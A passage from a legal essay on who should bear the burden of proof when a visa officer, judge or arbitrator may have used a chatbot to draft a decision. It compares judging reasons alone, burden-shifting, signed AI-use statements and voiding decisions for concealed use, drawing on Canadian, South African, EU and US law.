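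Winning a case also may not change how the authority works. Justice Battista sent the applications in *Mehrara* back to a different officer, and his order did not prohibit that officer from using Chinook.

Language models may also make this kind of challenge harder to win. The challenge in *Safarian* succeeded because the officer's reasons were illogical, and the one in *Khosravi* because the reasons did not properly answer the applicant's explanation. A chatbot with access to the file can write a paragraph that responds plausibly to the applicant's degree, business and study plan. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista held that the presence or absence of such analysis is enough to establish whether an officer considered the evidence. That test is sensible if the officer wrote the analysis, but an officer could pass it by pasting in a chatbot's analysis without opening the file.

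## Proposals to move the burden of proof to the authority

A chatbot can write the reasons for a decision without anyone opening the file, and lawyers disagree about how the law should respond. Some would continue to judge the reasons regardless of who wrote them. Others would require the authority to explain itself once a challenger has concrete evidence, or to attach a signed statement about AI use to every decision. The harshest proposal would void any decision whose author concealed AI drafting.

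### Judging the reasons, whoever wrote them

Some American scholars take a similar view to the Canadian judges who ask only whether a decision is reasonable. In a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Cary Coglianese argues that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency could not lower the ozone limit to 60 parts per billion by citing only ChatGPT's answers. A chatbot can recommend that limit and give plausible reasons by drawing on existing writing about ozone policy, but the agency would still need a thorough record to support it. *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, by Orbea and Froude, starts from the same duty of American agencies to examine the relevant data and explain their choices.

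On this view, the law needs no new rule about proof, because a refusal with bad reasons fails whether an officer, a template or a model produced them. The applicant does not have to find out which, and courts avoid inquiries into drafts and phones that could take longer than the case itself.

The approach works better for a national rule, such as an ozone limit, than for a visa decision, because the rule comes with a long public record that opponents can check line by line. A visa refusal may contain only one paragraph about the applicant, and a chatbot can write it. Supporters can reply that officials have always signed text that other people wrote, and that courts have seldom objected. The best case they can cite is a South African one about an arbitrator's assistant.

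### The award that an assistant drafted

In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the price of a pharmaceutical benefits business. The parties had agreed that he could have an assistant at 300 rand an hour. The assistant was Dario Milo, the lawyer who wrote about *FJL v TGO* in 2026. Reynolds dismissed both sides' claims and then sent out schedules of the hours he and Milo had worked. The sellers concluded from the schedules that Milo had written the award, and they asked the courts to set it aside.

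The sellers lost in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). The court asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment" and put the burden of proof on the sellers. The arbitrator, Reynolds, admitted that Milo had prepared the first draft. But he swore that he had discussed the merits with Milo throughout, had told him the intended result before the drafting began, and had then spent 15 hours considering and reworking the draft. The sellers offered no contrary facts. The court dismissed their inferences from the fee schedules as speculation, even though it found that Reynolds had made a "cardinal" mistake about who had to prove what.

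An officer who gives a model the result and the grounds, and then rewrites the model's draft, is doing roughly what Reynolds did. But the ruling is less useful to a department that has kept no records. The parties in South Africa knew about the assistant and had agreed to pay him. Reynolds was also a party to the court case, so he had to answer the allegation, and his fee schedules supported his account of the hours. Most visa applicants receive neither a sworn account of how the decision was drafted nor a timesheet showing the hours spent on it.

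Applying the case to AI, Milo accepts that a judge may use AI for research, summaries, editing and possibly help with drafting, provided the judge checks the output, but not that a judge may let AI make the decision.

People also treat a model's work differently from a clerk's. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, discuss the well-documented tendency to trust a computer's output too much, which can undermine a formal human check. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* describes how this happens in casework: once someone accepts a summary into a file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of the source. The summary may contain no false statement and still present a witness's hesitant account in confident administrative prose. In another Notice & Comment post, Jessica Tillipman warns that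 when government buyers are short of time, AI support can replace the decision it was meant to support, leaving conclusions in the record without the analysis behind them.

A clerk can do all of this too, but the difference that matters for proof is that someone can ask a clerk what the judge told him to write. Law360 Canada's *Decisions made by AI* argues that Canadian judicial review rests on the now-flawed assumption that only human beings take part in a decision. Whether reviewing the reasons is enough depends on how often good reasons conceal an unread file, which nobody has measured.

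### Making the authority answer a concrete doubt

A less drastic change would split the work of proof between the two sides. The challenger would have to show something specific, such as a cited source that does not exist or a reply that ignores the file. The authority would then have to produce its records or explain what happened, and would risk losing the point if it did neither.

The argument for moving the burden is mainly that the authority can find out more easily than the applicant whether AI was used. Mondaq's commentary on the Canadian cases describes a hypothetical applicant who has to hire an IT expert to testify about an AI tool. The department could look up the officer's account. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a related argument based on the Supreme Court of India's 2017 ruling on privacy. If an institution relies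 on what an AI system infers about a person, it should have to support the inference, because the person may be unable to disprove it. The paper is about what a model's score means, not who wrote a letter, but the person affected is at the same disadvantage.

Courts already order AI companies and their customers to hand over records, with uneven results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes what litigants requested and received. In the New York Times's copyright case against Microsoft, the December 2025 order covered 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealthcare had a claim closer to Adé's. They alleged that an AI tool had taken over decisions that their policies promised clinical staff and physicians would make. The court refused them the tool's data, rules and source code.

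The obvious objection to a two-step rule is that its effect depends on what counts as concrete. If the court demands too much, the applicant would already need the records to obtain them. If it accepts too little, every refused applicant can make the department carry out a search. European equality law has faced this difficulty for almost forty years.

### Equal pay and the opaque employer

*Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*, is a European Court of Justice case about a Danish company that paid individual supplements for factors such as mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. The union could not show why, because the system gave a woman no way to work out why her pay differed from a man's.

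The court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows a gap in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Requiring more of her would deprive her of effective legal protection.

The nearest equivalent to *Danfoss* for AI drafting would be a department that refuses to say how officers use chatbots and has an excess of detector flags across thousands of its letters. The analogy is imperfect. A department that sends out reasons and officers' notes would say that it is not *totally* opaque. Also, a pay gap is some evidence about every woman in the group, whereas an excess of flags could arise because AI drafted one letter in a hundred. If *Danfoss* applied to each letter, the department would also have to defend the 99 that its officers wrote themselves. *Danfoss* therefore suits a challenge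 to the practice as a whole better than a challenge to one refusal.

*Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH*, a 2012 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is more useful for a dispute over a single letter. Meister, a Russian systems engineer, applied twice to a German company for a software job without getting an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and wanted to see the file of whoever got the job. The court held that EU law gave her no right to it, but that an employer's refusal to give any access could be one of the facts from which a national court presumes discrimination. The court also pointed out that the company did not dispute that she was qualified, and that it had not interviewed her even after advertising the job again.

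Under the same approach, an applicant could ask the department whether the officer used a chatbot. She would have no right to an answer, but if the decision letter also contained an oddity, the department's silence would count alongside it. Silence alone would probably not be enough, since the court treated refusal as one factor among several.

### Product liability and the withdrawn AI directive

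The EU has gone further for people whom products injure. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, works roughly like this:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
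3. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant does disclose but the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.
5. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

A refused visa is not among the kinds of damage the directive covers. The directive is still an attractive model, because a claimant needs only a plausible case to see the records and the penalty for withholding them is automatic. Its weakness is that it requires disclosure only of records "at the defendant's disposal", and a department that deletes prompts every seven days will have deleted the relevant ones by the time anyone sues.

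The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure and presume, subject to rebuttal, that the defendant's fault had caused the harm, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the official explanation, "no foreseeable agreement", and notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked Europe's AI rules at a summit in Paris. The withdrawal became formal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

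The loss of the proposal matters less for official decisions than it might seem. Its preamble excluded harm that resulted from a human's assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. A department would have argued that this exclusion covered every letter an officer signs. A presumption about what AI caused also does little for someone who cannot show that AI was used.

### Records that no longer exist

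Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in American federal courts. It applies when information that a party should have preserved for current or expected litigation is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the information.

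Suppose an American agency's system deletes an officer's prompts after a week and the applicant sues in the third month. The agency has breached no duty, because nobody expected a lawsuit over the decision in the first week. If the applicant had written on the second day to say that she would sue and wanted the prompts kept, the agency would have had to stop the deletion. If it carelessly failed to do so, it would still face only a curative order. To get an adverse inference, she would have to prove intent, using evidence that the agency also holds.

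The rule rarely applies here anyway, because people who challenge an agency seldom get discovery, and it leaves organisations with a reason to keep fewer records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026), writing about companies, notes that prompts, outputs and logs fall within ordinary discovery, and that the other side can use a verbatim record that contradicts the official account. A lawyer advising an immigration department could recommend short retention for the same reason. A presumption that applies whenever records are missing, whatever the motive, would remove the advantage of keeping fewer of them.

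### A signed statement with every decision

Under the next proposal, every decision would carry a signed statement of whether anyone used AI, with which tool and for which task. The authority would keep the prompts, drafts and logs at least until the deadline for a challenge had passed. If the statement or the records were missing, the court would presume that AI had been used. A major advantage is that this would help people who have no initial evidence of AI use.

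Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, argues that opacity already puts a burden on the individual that is practically impossible to meet. He proposes that Polish authorities place an "Algorithm Card" in the file whenever they base a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The card would state the system's purpose, input data, general logic, version and error rates, and the authority would have to prove that the system was reliable and its use lawful. He argues that courts should treat a missing card as a significant procedural flaw and could begin doing so without waiting for legislation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record when an American agency adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases.

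Both documents describe a system but would not show what an officer asked it about a particular applicant, so they would have to accompany the signed statement rather than replace it.

The presumption has a precedent in the EU's newer equal-pay rules, which member states had to adopt by 7 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women* (2023) summarises the ordinary rule, under which the burden moves to the employer once a worker has shown facts that suggest discrimination. Chambers' *The EU Pay Transparency Directive* adds that the burden also moves when the employer's pay system lacks transparency or it has not done the required reporting, so the worker need not show such facts first. The directive spares an employer who proves that the lapse was minor and clearly unintentional. A rule for official decisions would need a similar exception for minor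 oversights, such as an officer forgetting to tick a box.

Logs may not be enough to settle the legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, gives a test for whether they are. A record E is enough to settle a disputed fact D only if there is some procedure f for which f(E) gives the true value of D in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two different histories leave an identical record but D is true in one and false in the other.

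Suppose one visa officer reads a file, decides to refuse, and then asks a chatbot "Should I refuse this?" as a check. Another asks the same question without having formed a view. The prompts, answers and timestamps could be identical, so the log cannot show whether the model chose the outcome. It could if officers had to type a line recording their provisional view before opening the tool.

The most serious objection is that presuming AI use may achieve nothing. Where courts judge the decision and not the tool, as in Canada, an applicant who has won the presumption would still have to show that the AI use mattered. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify what the court presumes, for instance that the model supplied the reasons and that nobody checked them against the file. They might well hesitate to attach such a heavy consequence to a missing form. The rule also cannot stop an officer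 who used a chatbot on her phone from signing "no AI used", though she would then be risking her job by making a false statement rather than merely ignoring a policy.

### Voiding decisions for hidden AI use

The last proposal would invalidate any decision in which the authority concealed its use of AI, even if the decision contained no error. Nobody has adopted it in full. The French rule on missing notices and the annulments in Payalef and Quebec go part of the way, but none depends on concealment alone. Justice Opperman's remarks in Johannesburg are closest in spirit, but they concern a machine making the decision, not a judge failing to disclose the use of one.

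Its best argument is that some people are owed a hearing and not just a correct answer. Milo connects Opperman's reasoning to a ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court in the dispute between the phone company Vodacom and Nkosana Makate, who came up with its "Please Call Me" service. The court said that judges must apply their reasoning to the material issues. Someone whose judge never did so has lost something even if the result was right. A more practical argument is that officials now have more to lose by admitting AI use than by hiding it.

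But the rule would cover a great many decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that some hardly need a human explanation, such as a ticket for a driver whom a camera filmed going through a red light, or a decision on an online application for a fishing licence. Voiding these because a model phrased the letter would protect nobody, and it could harm people whom the decision favoured. Unless only the person who lost could invoke the rule, a family could lose its residence permits because an officer had used ChatGPT to write the covering paragraph.

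The rule also still requires the applicant to prove that someone used AI, which is the hardest part. Officials would have more reason to leave no evidence of AI use, because its discovery would now invalidate the decision.

### One refusal letter under four rules

Three hypothetical refusals resemble Adé's, but have no disclaimer and describe her job duties correctly. The first cites a departmental policy that does not exist. The second is accurate throughout, but a good commercial detector flags the paragraphs about her. The third only sounds like a chatbot.

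| Rule | False citation | Detector flag only | Suspicion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the reasons | She wins if the policy mattered to the refusal | She loses if the reasons hold up | She loses |
| Two-step shift | She wins on the error, and the department must explain where the citation came from | The department must search its logs and get the officer's account; she loses if both are credible | She loses, and the department need not answer |
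| Signed statement and kept logs | She wins on the error, and the records should show its source | If the records are complete and support the statement, she loses; if not, the court presumes AI use | The same as with a flag, because the presumption does not depend on one |
| Invalidity for hidden AI use | She wins if the court infers AI use, and otherwise on the error | She probably loses if the officer credibly denies it on oath | She loses |

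A visa applicant who can point to a false citation in the decision wins under every burden-of-proof rule, so moving the burden to the authority adds little for that applicant. It could matter much more in an arbitration like the one in Quebec.

The proposals differ on how to treat a flag from an AI detector. A court applying the two-step rule should accept a flag as concrete evidence only if the test met the standards for expert evidence. Such a flag justifies questioning the department, but not a finding against an officer who answers convincingly.

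If the applicant has just a suspicion, only the signed statement helps her, and only if the department has failed to comply. Invalidity, the harshest of the four sanctions, does not help her in this case and helps very little if she has a flag.

### What the rules would cost

The threshold matters because it determines how much work the authority must do, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a department issues 100,000 refusals a year, and searching the logs and taking a short statement from the officer takes half an hour per case. If all 1,395 applicants with flagged letters in the earlier illustration asked for a search, the work would take about 700 hours, less than half of one employee's year. If every refused applicant demanded a search on suspicion, it would take 50,000 hours, or around thirty full-time staff. A signed statement for every letter, at one minute each, would take about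 1,700 hours, or one person's working year, not counting the cost of storing the records.

The low figure assumes that applicants use a good detector. But they will use a bad one if it helps their case, and some free detectors flag almost any text as AI-written. Courts would have to reject results from such detectors, or almost any applicant could meet the threshold.

Courts can also punish reckless accusations. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa made the sellers pay Reynolds's costs on a punitive scale because they kept accusing him of impropriety over his mistakes. Such an order is a reasonable deterrent between companies with a R49 million contract, but if used against asylum seekers it would mostly deter those who have good cases and no money.

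Defensive disclosure is harder to prevent, because if silence triggers a presumption, the department has even more reason to print a vague disclaimer on every letter. The rule could treat a statement that would fit any letter as silence. An officer would then have to name the tool and the task, such as "Copilot, to correct grammar", which someone could later check against a log.

The equal-pay analogy fails here because it is close to impossible to prove that nobody used AI. Danfoss could meet its burden by showing what it paid supplements for and why. A department can offer only its logs, the letter's version history and the officer's oath, none of which proves that she did not use AI on her phone. If the law demanded more, honest officers would lose too.

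This is a good reason to move the burden of production and leave the burden of persuasion where it is, at least on the question of AI use. Another option is to ask how the official reached the decision instead of whether AI drafted it. Reynolds explained how he had reached his own view and what he had done to the draft, and his fee schedule supported him. He did not have to prove that he had no help with the drafting. An officer with a dated note of her provisional decision could give a similar explanation in a few minutes, whatever software she had used.

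### Judges and arbitrators

These proposals are hard to apply to courts. A department whose refusal is challenged is a party to the case and has the records, whereas a judge whose decision is appealed is not a party. If the appeal court in *FJL v TGO* had moved the burden of proof, the burden would have fallen on the mother, who knew no more than the father about how the acting judge had written his judgment. Santé Québec was in a similar position when it had to defend an award that it had not drafted.

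Asking the judge to answer instead would expose judges to the kind of pressure that judicial independence is meant to prevent. A litigant who disliked a ruling could allege AI use to put the judge on the defensive, and judges with unpopular cases would face this most often. A statement within the judgment, as Colombia requires, avoids this problem because the judge makes it before anyone has complained. But a presumption against a judge who omitted the statement would still punish the winning party, who would have to pay for a second hearing.

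A body that supervises judges could inspect court logs in confidence and refer a case back only if it found that a model had decided the case. The losing party would have to trust the body's findings.

Arbitration can avoid much of the dispute through consent, because everyone knows from the start that a model writes the first draft. As Milo explains, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The tool summarises each side's submissions and drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The parties can check and correct the summaries before they reach the arbitrator, which British asylum claimants cannot do.
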